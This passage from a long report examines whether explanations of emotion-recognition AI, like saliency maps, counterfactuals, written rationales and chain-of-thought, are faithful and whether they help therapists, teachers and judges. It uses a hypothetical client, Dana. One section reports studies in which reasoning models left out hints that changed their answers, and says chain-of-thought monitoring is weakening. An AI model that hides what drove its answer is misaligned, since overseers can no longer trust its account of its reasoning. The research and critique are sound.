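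*Looking in the mirror* (2025) argues that counterfactual photos also may not reflect how the classifier separates one label from another, and that existing methods produce only a single example. The network that generates the new face may also change more than the expression. If it smoothed Dana's skin and brightened the light while removing her distress, a viewer couldn't tell which of these changes had affected the score.

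Language models can write counterfactuals to explain their own outputs. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks a model to label a film review and then make the smallest edit that would flip its label. In the example from the study's instructions, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The edit replaces every opinion in the sentence, so a reader can't tell which of them produced the label.

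### Tests with random weights and missing pixels

The simplest test of a saliency map is to replace the model's trained weights with random numbers and draw the map again. If the map explains what the model learned, it should change completely. When Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran this test in 2018, Grad-CAM's maps did change, but those of some other popular methods looked almost the same, because the methods were mostly tracing edges in the image. On a face, the strongest edges are around the eyes, brows and mouth, so a method that failed this test could produce a convincing map of Dana's expression from a network that had learned nothing about expressions.

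In the deletion test, software blanks out the pixels that a map ranks highest and records how quickly the score falls. The insertion test starts from a blank image and puts those pixels back first. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* ran both tests on 200 images. Grad-CAM did better than a newer version, Grad-CAM++, and clearly better than a random ranking.

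That study used pictures of hands, so its result may not carry over to faces. *Explaining Complex Emotion Recognition in Social Robots* (2025) preferred Grad-CAM++ on emotion models because it gave the most stable and interpretable heatmaps. The easiest method to read isn't always the most faithful, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. The deletion test also has LIME's weakness, because most training sets contain nothing like a half-blank face.

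### Do explanations survive retraining?

Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) tested attribution methods on speech in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*. They trained the same network nine times for each task, changing only the random starting point. The tasks were to identify the speaker, the speaker's gender, or the meaning of a spoken command. The nine copies were at least 99% accurate on average and almost always gave the same answers. The researchers then used each attribution method to select the most important 20% of every recording and measured how much the selections for two copies overlapped. Two random selections would overlap by about 20%.

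Agreement was mostly poor. LIME was barely better than random when it altered the sound in hundredth-of-a-second slices. Integrated Gradients was generally the most consistent, but it stayed below 50% on most tasks. Adding up the scores over whole words didn't help. The methods were acceptably consistent only when the researchers removed entire words from spoken commands. This makes sense, because a command to turn on the lights depends on a few particular words, whereas clues to a speaker's gender are spread through the whole recording.

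None of the tasks involved emotion. But tone of voice is spread through a recording in much the same way, so attributions for a voice-based distress score would probably be unstable too. If the vendor retrained the software between Dana's session and her hearing, the score could stay at 0.80 while the explanation highlighted a different part of the conversation.

One objection to this test is that two copies of a network could reach the same answer from different clues, so two different explanations could both be faithful. Shen and colleagues assume that their copies used similar clues, which is plausible given how closely the answers matched but hard to prove. If the objection is right, the reason for a score depends partly on a random number that someone chose before training, which is not very comforting for Dana's lawyer.

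### When methods disagree

Different explanation methods often rank the same model's features differently. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem in 2022, and found that the data scientists they questioned had no principled way to resolve it and that many just chose a favourite method.

*Beyond saliency* contains an example from emotion recognition, although Nasr and colleagues don't present it as one. They applied two methods to the same network, using recordings it had labelled correctly. One method masks parts of the spectrogram and measures how far the score falls, and the other traces the score backwards through the network. The table gives the average pitch, in semitones above a fixed low note, of the moments each method picked out.

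| Label | Masking method | Tracing method |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 26.8 | 14.5 |
| Happiness | 11.9 | 20.4 |

Someone using the masking method would conclude that the network relied on high-pitched moments for fear and lower ones for happiness, while someone using the tracing method would conclude the opposite. The figures varied a lot between recordings, so part of the reversal could be noise. But a user normally sees only one method's output for one recording, and would have no sign that another method would have given a different explanation.

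In court, each side could choose the explanation method that suited it. If the prosecution's chart attributed the inference to Dana's pauses and the defence's chart attributed it to background noise, both could be unaltered outputs of reputable software.

### What attribution cannot do even in theory

A better method might not solve this. In 2024, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently flexible models, any complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing at some basic questions about a model's behaviour. A method is linear, roughly, if its explanation of two models added together is the sum of its explanations of each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

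One of those questions is whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the score. Dana's brow has a Shapley value of 0.40, but that value comes from a comparison with the average face, which is quite unlike hers. It doesn't show that lowering her brow a little further would raise the score. The score might stay the same or even fall, perhaps because an extremely low brow looks more like anger.

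Attribution can still be useful, because the theorem is about what a method can guarantee for every possible model, and simpler models leave less room for surprises. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question first and then answering it by running the model many times. If Dana's therapist wants to know whether background noise affects the score, an engineer can add noise to the recording and check whether the score changes. That answers her question more directly than a chart of Shapley values would.

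### Written reasons

A written rationale is the easiest explanation to read, and at first sight the closest to what a therapist or judge would want.

A language model can write the rationale for another model's inference. In Macchiarulo, De Carolis and colleagues' *XFERa*, a network labels the emotion in a face, Grad-CAM marks the areas important to that label, and OpenFace measures the action units (facial movements). GPT-4 then receives the label and a list of the movements in the marked areas, and writes a short explanation for a lay reader. Because GPT-4 had no part in choosing the label, its explanation is not a report of its own reasoning.

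The published algorithm also begins with the action units that theory associates with the predicted emotion, and keeps those that fall mostly in the marked areas. Because the explanation can list only these action units, it will nearly always sound sensible, and it could never mention poor lighting, even if that were why the network labelled Dana sad. When 22 people rated how much such explanations increased their confidence in the model, 77% gave the top mark. The network was right about 87% of the time on the image collection it was trained for and 66% on another.

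Newer systems use one multimodal language model to choose the label and write the reasons, but this doesn't guarantee that those reasons led to the label. If the model writes "distress" first, the reasons come too late to have caused it. If it writes the reasons first, they can influence the label, but so can anything in the recording that they leave out.

Training often does little to connect a model's explanation to the emotion it names. *Emotion-Coherent Reasoning for Multimodal LLMs via Emotional Rationale Verifier* (2025) points out that developers mostly reward a model for naming the right emotion, with no penalty if the explanation doesn't fit it. In *Learning What to Attend First*, Rha, Yeo and colleagues (2025) describe what they call reasoning drift, in which the model relies more on what it has already written and less on the face and voice as its explanation gets longer. An early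 mistake, such as "she looks tense", can then shape the rest of the explanation.

### Evidence that was never there

Han, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models describe evidence they have received in *Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning*. They hid the video, left the sound on and asked questions such as "Does the video show a frown?" One model said yes because the speaker sounded angry. They also ran the reverse test, hiding the sound and asking about the voice.

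Four existing models correctly answered 35% to 57% of the questions about hidden video and 26% to 38% of those about hidden sound. These results suggest that it wouldn't be unusual for a model that received no sound to describe Dana's voice as trembling. Han and colleagues trained a model to change its claims about a face or voice when that input was missing. It reached 76% for video and 51% for sound, which is a big improvement, though it still got about half the sound questions wrong.

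Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, ran a stricter test on faces. Their model first turns a photo into a list of internal numbers, one for each action unit (a facial movement). It then uses the list to choose an emotion, and a small language model uses it to write the reasons. The researchers set one action unit's number to zero, which removes that movement for the rest of the model, and checked whether the written reasons still mentioned it. When the language model wrote freely, it dropped the missing movement only 6% of the time, because it had learned which movements people usually mention together.

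They then made it hard for the language model to name any action unit whose internal number was low. The written reasons then dropped the missing movement 62% of the time. This is probably the most promising result for written rationales, since the constraint ties the reasons to the internal numbers and doesn't rely on the model to describe itself accurately.

It also shows that an explanation can faithfully describe how a model reached a judgement even when the model's evidence or conclusion is wrong. Huynh and colleagues trained the model to follow a diagram of which facial movements indicate which emotions. When the diagram was learned from noisy labels, the model followed it closely, but only 24% of the movements it relied on were actually present in the face. With an established diagram from psychology, the figure rose to 59%, but the model still chose the right emotion from seven options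 only about a third of the time.

The researchers had a firmer check for pain because a standard pain score is defined by six particular action units, while no comparable formula exists for distress. Their training raised the overlap between the movements the model relied on and those six units from 0.08 to 0.57.

Wu and colleagues list three ways researchers check emotion rationales: another model can score the evidence, the system can assess its own output, or researchers can change the evidence and compare the results. The first two can catch a claim that contradicts the video, but they can't establish that the claim affected the label. Researchers have to change the evidence to test that, as Han, Huynh and their colleagues did.

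### What reasoning models leave out

Many language models now write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because the steps come first, they can contribute to the answer, but it is unclear how much they omit.

Researchers usually test this with hints. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the model should mention it in its written reasoning. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

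*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The worst model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases, and the best model's in 89.9%. The rate also varied by type of hint, and was only 53.9% for hints that appealed to somebody's opinion. This type is the most likely to matter in Dana's case. If her file contained a note saying "counsellor thinks she is in crisis", a model could raise its score because of the note and then attribute the score to her brow.

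Using a keyword search, Young also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Many products show users only the answer, so a therapist could miss an acknowledgement that the developer has on file. In a legal dispute, her lawyer should ask for the full text, including the reasoning.

These were general-knowledge and science questions, so the percentages shouldn't be applied directly to emotion scores. The percentages also depend on how researchers define an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates almost 13 percentage points apart. Still, none of the models acknowledged every hint that changed its answer.

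Two other tests would be easy to adapt to emotion AI. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) has a model end its answer with a list of the outside information it relied on, then compares the list with what influenced the answer. The model may leave out something that mattered or name something that didn't. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) gives a model two inputs and asks what it would have answered from each alone, then runs it on each alone to check. A vendor could do the same with Dana's face and voice. If the rationale credited her face but her voice alone also produced "distress", the therapist would know that the rationale was at best incomplete.

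Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute warned in December that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, the institute found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down any steps. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some changes have come faster than expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, improves models' ability to reason without writing.

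Those studies are about difficult problems and monitoring AI agents. But a model that can solve hard problems without visible steps can very likely label a face without them too. The paragraph about Dana's brow may therefore have no effect on the score.

Written reasoning is still useful. If it includes "the counsellor's note suggests a crisis, so I will score this highly", a reader learns that the note may have raised the score and can check by removing it. A suspicious reason in the text is a good cue to investigate, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the model had none.

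### Looking inside the model

Some researchers study a model's internal activity instead of relying on its own explanation. They give a language model many texts about an emotion, such as fear, and look for a pattern in its internal numbers that appears with fear and not with other emotions. Finding the pattern shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, they strengthen or suppress the pattern and see whether the output changes.

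In 2025 Ala Tak and colleagues studied several language models that infer emotions from text. They found that the relevant information was concentrated in particular parts of the models. They also altered the models' internal representations of appraisals, which are judgements such as how pleasant a situation is or who is responsible for it. The inferred emotions mostly changed as psychological theory would predict. This is better evidence about how a model works than any explanation the model could write, because the researchers changed a suspected cause and observed the effect.

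The same approach could test a rationale. If a model wrote that Dana's score reflected hopelessness, an engineer could suppress its representation of hopelessness and run the recording again. If the score stayed at 0.80, that would be strong evidence against the rationale, although the model might hold the same information elsewhere.

The engineer would need access to the model's internal numbers, which a company selling scores over the internet normally doesn't provide. She would also have to trust researchers' names for the patterns. A pattern called "hopelessness" may respond to any mention of the future, much as a "distress" score may respond to a low brow.

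## Do explanations help people judge the output better?

Suppose an engineer's tests confirmed that Dana's score depended on signs of hopelessness in her voice. Her therapist would have a faithful explanation, but she might ignore it, misread it, or find it so convincing that she never asked Dana whether she felt hopeless. Only experiments with people can show which of these is likely.

Those experiments measure four different outcomes, and it is easy to mistake success at one for success at another.

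| Outcome | Usual measure | For Dana's therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | Ratings of clarity or satisfaction | She finds the chart helpful |
| Understanding the model | Predicting what it will output | She knows that long pauses raise the score |
| Trusting the model | Ratings, or how often people follow it | She is inclined to believe the 0.80 |
| Deciding correctly | Comparison with a known right answer | She makes an urgent call only if Dana needs one |

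CHiRPE's ratings measured liking, and the interviews with Danish screeners were mostly about trust.

### How a better average can hide over-reliance

Over-reliance means following a system's output when it is wrong. A study that reports only average accuracy can miss it. Suppose a therapist must decide which of 100 clients need an urgent call, and the software is right about 80 of them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
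|---|---|---|
| Right outputs she follows (of 80) | 60 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs she rejects (of 20) | 10 | 2 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 70 | 78 |

Her average improves, but only because the explanations make her agree with the software more often. She used to catch half of its mistakes and now catches a tenth of them. If the software were right only half the time, and she kept the same habits, her correct decisions would fall from about 63 to about 53. Emotion AI may well be closer to that level of accuracy, so a useful experiment has to include wrong outputs and report the results for them separately.

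### Learning which faces to pull

For *I think you need help! Here's why*, Nahulanthran, Vered and colleagues (2024) had 20 people, mostly from their university in Melbourne, steer a dot across a grid while avoiding obstacles and moving enemies. A camera filmed each player's face. If software labelled most of a two-second stretch as anger, fear, sadness, disgust or surprise, it offered the player a hint about where the enemies would go next.

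Half the players knew only that the software detected emotions from video and used them to trigger hints. The other half watched a five-minute film about which emotions triggered hints and which action units contributed to each emotion. During the game, this second group could also open a panel that listed the action units behind the latest label. The explanation described the model's real inputs, because the software detected action units and then used rules to turn them into an emotion.

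| Average | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hints triggered per game | 0.66 | 2.76 |
| Collisions with enemies per game | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Score in a test where only facial expressions moved the dot | 26.7 | 53.8 |

Players who got the explanation also reported more trust and accepted more of the hints. They didn't finish more games or have significantly more fuel left at the end. The analysis seems to treat all 180 games as independent, although only 20 people played them, so the difference in collisions is less certain than it looks.

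The explanation improved understanding. All ten players who received it could name emotions that triggered hints, while nine of the other ten made some wrong guesses, such as a thinking or confused face. But the players used what they had learned to make the right faces on purpose. Someone who scowls to get a hint may not be angry, so the explanation gave players more control over the software while making its labels less reliable evidence of how they felt.

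This is harmless in a game, but in a courtroom, a defendant who knew which movements a program counted as remorse could practise them. In a classroom, Dana could learn to stop her distress from showing on the dashboard. She still needs an explanation to contest a score, but a court should be wary of any score that a person could change after five minutes of instruction.

### Putting facial movements into words

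A larger experiment compared action units with the standard explanation methods. Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition*, built a method called DEFAULTS, which has three steps:

1. A neural network labels the emotion in a photo.
2. A second network takes the first one's internal numbers and emotion scores, and predicts which of 15 action units are active.
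3. The software lists the active ones in words, such as "Nose Wrinkled", and outlines the matching parts of the face.

The researchers recruited 280 adults online and divided them into seven groups. One group got no explanation. Three got pictures from LIME, SHAP or a saliency map, and three got action units as text, as outlines or as both. Everyone first studied examples of right and wrong labels, then looked at 28 new photos. The model had mislabelled half of these, which is close to the error rate of the best systems on that collection. For each photo, people said what emotion they saw and what emotion they thought the model would choose, but they never saw its actual choice.

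| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | No significant difference |
| Predicting the model's label | Text helped, with or without outlines, but no type of picture helped on its own |
| Trust that people reported | No significant difference |
| Trust that matched the model's accuracy | All three action-unit formats helped, but LIME, SHAP and saliency maps did not |
| Recognising the emotion | No significant difference |

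Most explanations of face systems are pictures, so it is useful to know that the pictures failed. A label such as "Nose Wrinkled" at least describes a movement, unlike a highlighted patch.

The result for recognising emotions is less encouraging. The researchers used that question to check that the groups had similar ability, but people could see the explanations when they answered it. The result therefore also suggests that the explanations didn't help people read faces, although they did help people predict the software.

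The measure of matched trust doesn't show whether people knew the right label. It compares the emotion they saw in a photo with the one they expected the model to choose. If the model was right, people scored a point when their two answers matched, even if both were wrong. For example, someone who saw sadness in a fearful face and expected the model to choose sadness would count as trusting it appropriately. If the model was wrong, any two different answers scored a point. People could still score higher by sensing when the model would fail, since giving matching answers every time would score only 50%.

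The explanations in DEFAULTS may also partly repeat the label. In the 2024 game, the action units determined the emotion, whereas in DEFAULTS the second network receives the emotion scores before it predicts the action units. A high disgust score alone could therefore make "Nose Wrinkled" more likely to appear. People might then guess the label correctly from the list of action units without learning why the model predicted it.

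### Comparing one voice with another

Zhang and Lim (2022), in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, tested explanations for voices. Their model labelled recordings of actors reading short sentences in eight emotional styles, and it could explain a label in three ways:

- a colour bar marking the moments that mattered most
- recordings of the same actor saying the same words with other emotions
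- a list of cues, such as loudness and speaking rate, stating whether each was higher, lower or similar in the other recording

The researchers had hoped to generate the comparison recordings with AI, but they used real ones because a classifier recognised the intended emotion in only 30.7% of the generated clips.

The researchers recruited 175 crowd workers and excluded 14 who never played a clip. The rest listened to recordings with no explanation, with the colour bar, with the comparison clips, with the clips with cues, or with all three explanations together. As in the 2025 face study, participants didn't see the model's label. They divided their confidence among the eight emotions, and the researchers measured the share they gave to the correct one.

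Comparison clips with cues helped significantly. Clips alone had a weaker effect that missed the study's strict threshold, and the colour bar didn't help. Combining all three didn't help either, even though that group also saw the clips and cues. The colour bar may have distracted people.

Here too, how helpful people found an explanation did not match how well they decided with it. They rated all the explanations as more helpful than none, though only marginally so for the colour bar, and they were about equally confident in every group. One participant praised the bar for showing which part was most important, then chose the wrong emotion. In a smaller earlier study, another participant thought the bar showed changes in tone.

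This is the best evidence that an explanation can help people identify an emotion, but the researchers chose only recordings that the model had labelled correctly. The model was wrong about a fifth of the time in its own tests, and nobody knows whether the cues would have made those mistakes more convincing. The correct answer was also just the emotion the actor was told to perform. Dana's therapist probably wouldn't have recordings of Dana saying the same sentence when calm, frightened and sad, and even if she did, she couldn't look up the right answer.

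### When clinicians get wrong advice

None of these three experiments tested whether people would follow a wrong label. Maia Jacobs and colleagues tested something similar in 2021 with antidepressant recommendations. They gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients with depression and asked them to choose a treatment, sometimes with a machine-learning system's recommendation and one of several kinds of explanation. A panel of experts in psychiatric drugs had decided on the right answers, and some of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

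The recommendations didn't significantly improve the clinicians' choices overall. When a wrong recommendation came with a brief, easy-to-interpret explanation, clinicians made significantly worse choices than when they decided alone. This is a problem for designers, because busy clinicians would probably ask for that kind of explanation.

Later experiments in general medicine have mostly had similar results. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital clinicians on patients with acute breathing problems. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right about 73% of the time. With an ordinary AI model, this rose to about 76%, and to about 77% if the model also showed heat maps on the chest X-ray. The researchers then substituted models with built-in biases, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. Accuracy fell to about 62%, and heat maps raised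 it only to about 64%, a difference that could have been chance. The maps often highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, but most clinicians didn't take this as a warning.

Training may not solve the problem either. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Doctors who got advice from a language model that included deliberate errors scored about 73% on diagnosis, compared with about 85% for those whose advice had none. Therapists who have taken an AI course may likewise miss a wrong distress score.

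These doctors could at least check the advice against symptoms, test results and medical knowledge. Dana's therapist can ask Dana, who is a better source than the score, but this helps only if the therapist asks before making up her mind.

### Making people think first

Making people form their own view before they see the system's can reduce over-reliance. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 on 199 people, who had to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing a suggestion and an explanation, but didn't eliminate it.

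People gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would tend to reject the safer designs. These designs also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call a high need for cognition.

Deciding first can make people stubborn as well as careful. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read animal X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. A judge who had already written that Dana showed no remorse might also defend that view against good evidence.

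How much this matters depends on how accurate the output is. A therapist who rejects correct warnings from an accurate tool could miss a client in danger. If only 3 in 10 of a school's distress flags are right, a teacher's scepticism does less harm, provided he still checks on the flagged students. He would also have to record his own judgement of each student before seeing the flags, which isn't realistic with 30 students in the room.

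Explanations can reduce over-reliance without any such rule if they make an answer easy to check. In a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, people working on hard mazes were less likely to follow an AI's wrong answer when the explanation made its route quick to verify. They seemed to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right.

That result may be the best guide to when explanations will help with emotion AI. A therapist can easily check a long pause by following a timestamp to it, but can't easily check Dana's distress from any picture of her brow, because the feeling isn't visible in the picture.

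### More trust in the same predictions

If people can't check an output, an explanation may still make them trust it more. In *Emotion-Adaptive Large Language Model–Driven Clinical Decision Support*, Zhang, Bae and colleagues (2026) tested a system that estimates from phone and fitness-tracker data whether somebody is intoxicated with cannabis, with a chatbot that explains the estimate. In the new version, software also analyzes the user's own face and messages, and the chatbot gives a more detailed and supportive explanation if the user seems stressed or unsure.

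Thirty-three people tried both this version and a plain one, in varying order, and rated each from 1 to 10. On one question about clarity, the average was 8.09 for this version and 6.39 for the plain one. On a rating of trust, the averages were 7.85 and 5.91. Usability and satisfaction were also higher with this version.

Both versions used the same method to predict intoxication, so trust rose by almost two points without the predictions becoming more accurate. That could be good if people had trusted the plain version too little, but the study compared ratings and didn't test whether anyone could spot a wrong prediction. The chatbot in the new version had also learned from examples of motivational interviewing, a supportive counselling style, so its manner may explain some of the higher ratings.

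The study refers to ratings by "clinical practitioners" when describing its statistics, but only four of the 33 participants were clinicians or medical experts, and 20 were graduate students. The design also adds a second emotion inference, about the person reading the explanation. If Dana's therapist frowned at the 0.80 because she doubted it, such a system might read the frown as confusion and reassure her.

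### An explanation that discourages appeals

In an experiment reported in November 2026, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a case that a court had decided with the help of AI, according to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. Some read about how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third group got no explanation. Participants gave all their answers on seven-point scales.

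| Average | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The press release doesn't name the paper. It is probably *Explanation matters*, which the law professor Brian Barry presented at a workshop in 2025, according to Trinity College Dublin's page *Professor Brian Barry*. The subject matches, and a FindAPhD notice lists Barry and Marius Claudy, the researcher quoted in the release, as joint supervisors of a project on public trust in AI court decisions.

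The headline is slightly overstated. Even with an explanation, people's confidence in the process was barely above the scale's midpoint, their emotional confidence was below it, and they still leaned towards appealing.

The researchers see the results as evidence of a fairer procedure. People who got an explanation felt more respected, and respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, supports this view. In its two experiments, people considered AI judges less fair than human ones, but the gap narrowed when the AI's decisions were easier to interpret. Someone who understands why she lost may also reasonably decide not to spend money on a hopeless appeal.

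The published results could also mean that explanations lead people to accept mistakes. Appeals correct errors as well as letting litigants be heard, and the results don't separate correct rulings from wrong ones. If explanations reduce appeals against both equally, more wrong rulings will stand.

The most worrying result is from the group that read only a general description of how the AI worked. Such a description contains nothing about the person's own case, so it can't help her tell whether the court made a mistake in it. It still lowered the intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of how the AI had reached its recommendation.

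Both readings could be true. A court could treat Dana with respect by explaining how an emotion score works, and her greater trust could then stop her from pointing out that her score was wrong. To find out, researchers would have to give some people an explanation that revealed an error and see whether those people appealed more. Until then, a court shouldn't treat a fall in appeals as evidence that its explanations are good.

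### Almost nobody has tested the people who would use the score

All three experiments on explaining emotion recognition used lay volunteers, 461 in total after exclusions, and none recruited practising therapists, teachers or judges as a group. The 859 people in the Dublin experiment were also members of the public. That suits a study of litigants, but the results don't show how judges would use an explanation.

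The Jacobs and Jabbour studies tested 677 clinicians in total, but only on choosing drugs and diagnosing breathing problems. The cannabis study included four clinicians or medical experts, a category that covered physicians, nurses and counsellors, so at most four of its participants were therapists. No experiment described here tested how teachers or judges respond to different explanations.

For some purposes, laypeople may be a fair substitute for these professionals. A therapist has no special training in reading saliency maps, and could easily misread a colour bar as the crowd workers did. But an online test with photos of strangers leaves out what a therapist knows about her client, how little time a teacher has, and a judge's duty to give reasons that survive an appeal.

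There is a little more evidence on how judges use scores, but it doesn't cover explanations of them. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues arranged for a judge to receive risk scores in a random selection of real bail cases. They reported in 2023 that the scores made little difference to the judge's decisions overall. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decision making, likewise concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also finds substantial gaps in research on how judges respond to AI advice.

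Another review, the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), found that evaluations of AI in the justice system cover efficiency and task performance well but cover fairness, and whether people understand what is happening to them, much less. A modest effect on decisions could mean either that judges follow the good scores and reject the bad ones or that they ignore every score.

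## How far do current tools fall short, and what could close the gap?

Judges, therapists and teachers need to tell good emotion scores from bad ones to know which to follow, and six pieces of information would help them do this. The table's last column shows which of these the best current tools supply, which is often more than ordinary products offer.

| What they need to know | Therapist's use | Teacher's use | Judge's use | Current tools |
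|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the software measured | Find the moment and ask Dana about it | Look at Dana | Compare it with the recording | Supplied |
| Whether the label is valid | Decide if the score belongs in a formulation | Avoid mistaking quiet for distress | Rule on admissibility | Absent |
| How often such outputs are wrong for people like Dana | Decide how much more to check | Choose between a quiet word and a call home | Weigh the score or exclude it | Partly supplied |
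| What else could explain the signal | Compare formulations | Consider tiredness or boredom | Test each side's account | Absent |
| What would change the output | Spot a score that depends on a bad microphone | Little use during a lesson | Let Dana's lawyer test the software | Partly supplied |
| Who can correct it | Amend the clinical record | Remove a false flag | Order a correction | Absent |

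OpenFace and similar toolkits list the facial movements they detect, but commercial products often disclose less. *The Body-Algorithm-Emotion Loop* (2026), which describes an art installation about emotion AI, points out that users of commercial systems can't see the measured values or the thresholds.

Error rates count as partly supplied because makers seldom break them down far enough. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested text models on 875 tweets. For the tweets with the most African American Vernacular English (AAVE), only African American annotators fluent in the dialect supplied the correct labels. SpanEmo, a popular model, wrongly reported anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets in General American English and 60% of those in AAVE.

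Tools rarely list other possible explanations for a cue, even when researchers know some. A table in *Interpretable Multimodal Classification with Linear Discriminant Tree Ensembles* (2026) links a lowered brow to sadness, anger and fear. Concentration or bright sunlight could also cause it. Counterfactual explanations can show what would change an output, but usually they show only one of many possible changes. None of the emotion tools described so far gives Dana a way to get a wrong score corrected.

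### Three accounts of "distress 0.80"

Here is what each professional would ideally read instead of the number. The details are invented, and a dagger (†) marks each sentence that no current tool could truthfully include.

For the therapist:

> The program compared Dana's face and voice with recordings of adults. Her score rose mainly at 4:10, when she lowered her brow and paused for six seconds. Without the pause, her score would have been 0.55. † Among students in therapy who score 0.80, about half say they felt distressed. † For Dana, poor sleep is a more likely explanation. You could ask her what was happening at 4:10.

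For the teacher:

> Dana has had her head down for nine minutes and has stopped typing. † At this school, about 3 in 10 of these flags are right. † She is probably tired. You could quietly ask her how she is getting on. † If the flag is wrong, you can delete it everywhere, including from her file.

For the judge:

> The software analysed all twelve minutes of the recording, and an independent examiner got the same score of 0.80. The software learned from labels that strangers gave to video clips. Dana's lawyer has tested a copy of it. † It wrongly reports distress in 12 of every 100 defendants who speak at sentencing. † In a defendant, a score of 0.80 indicates remorse rather than fear.

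More work could justify some of the marked sentences. A school could follow up its flags for a year and count how many were right, and a company could easily add a delete button. But justifying the last marked sentence for the judge would require an independent way to find out which defendants are remorseful, which nobody has.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued for building models that people can follow from the start. A post-hoc explanation can't match a black box perfectly, because one that did could replace it. If explanations are wrong for one person in ten and nobody knows which, users have reason to doubt every explanation.

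Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the program that scored Eric Loomis. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. A judge could check those rules by hand, whereas COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistyped 1% of them, more than half of the files would contain an error.

Rudin thinks the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth, at least for data with meaningful features such as age. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team find mistakes in the data, and fixing those mistakes improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes her proposed rule that nobody should use a black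 box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

That rule suits a tool based on questionnaires, like the one the Danish screeners tried. Recordings are harder because a single sound sample or pixel means nothing by itself. Transcripts fall in between, and results from CHiRPE, the psychosis-risk tool, partly support Rudin. When Fong and colleagues divided the transcripts by symptom and summarised them, one version's accuracy rose from 84% to 91%. Another version cleared about twice as many healthy people but caught slightly fewer of those at risk. The classifiers were still black boxes, so this shows only that a structure clinicians recognise doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

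Comparing accuracy also makes more sense for COMPAS, whose predictions researchers can check, than for emotion AI. If an interpretable emotion model scores five points lower than a black box, the gap may only mean that it agrees less often with strangers who labelled some videos. That could be worth accepting if Dana's therapist can find the model's mistakes, although an interpretable model can still be invalid.

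### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model is an attempt to get readable reasons from raw recordings. A network first turns a recording, x, into named concepts such as "long pauses" or "slow speech". A second model then predicts the label from those concepts alone:

concepts = g(x), label = f(concepts)

If Dana's therapist knew that the pauses came from a bad internet connection, she could change "long pauses" to "no" and get a new score.

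Zhang and Hain (2026) tested this on emotional speech in *From Speech to Editable Concepts*. Their concepts were the transcript, pitch, loudness, speech rate, and the speaker's estimated age and gender. A language model read a written list of these and chose an emotion. The researchers trained the model for each task, then compared its best results from the list with its best results from the audio itself. The scores are averaged across emotions and reflect both missed cases and false alarms, with 100 being perfect.

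| Recordings | From concepts | From audio | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D: actors saying twelve fixed sentences | 45.6 | 78.7 | 33.1 |
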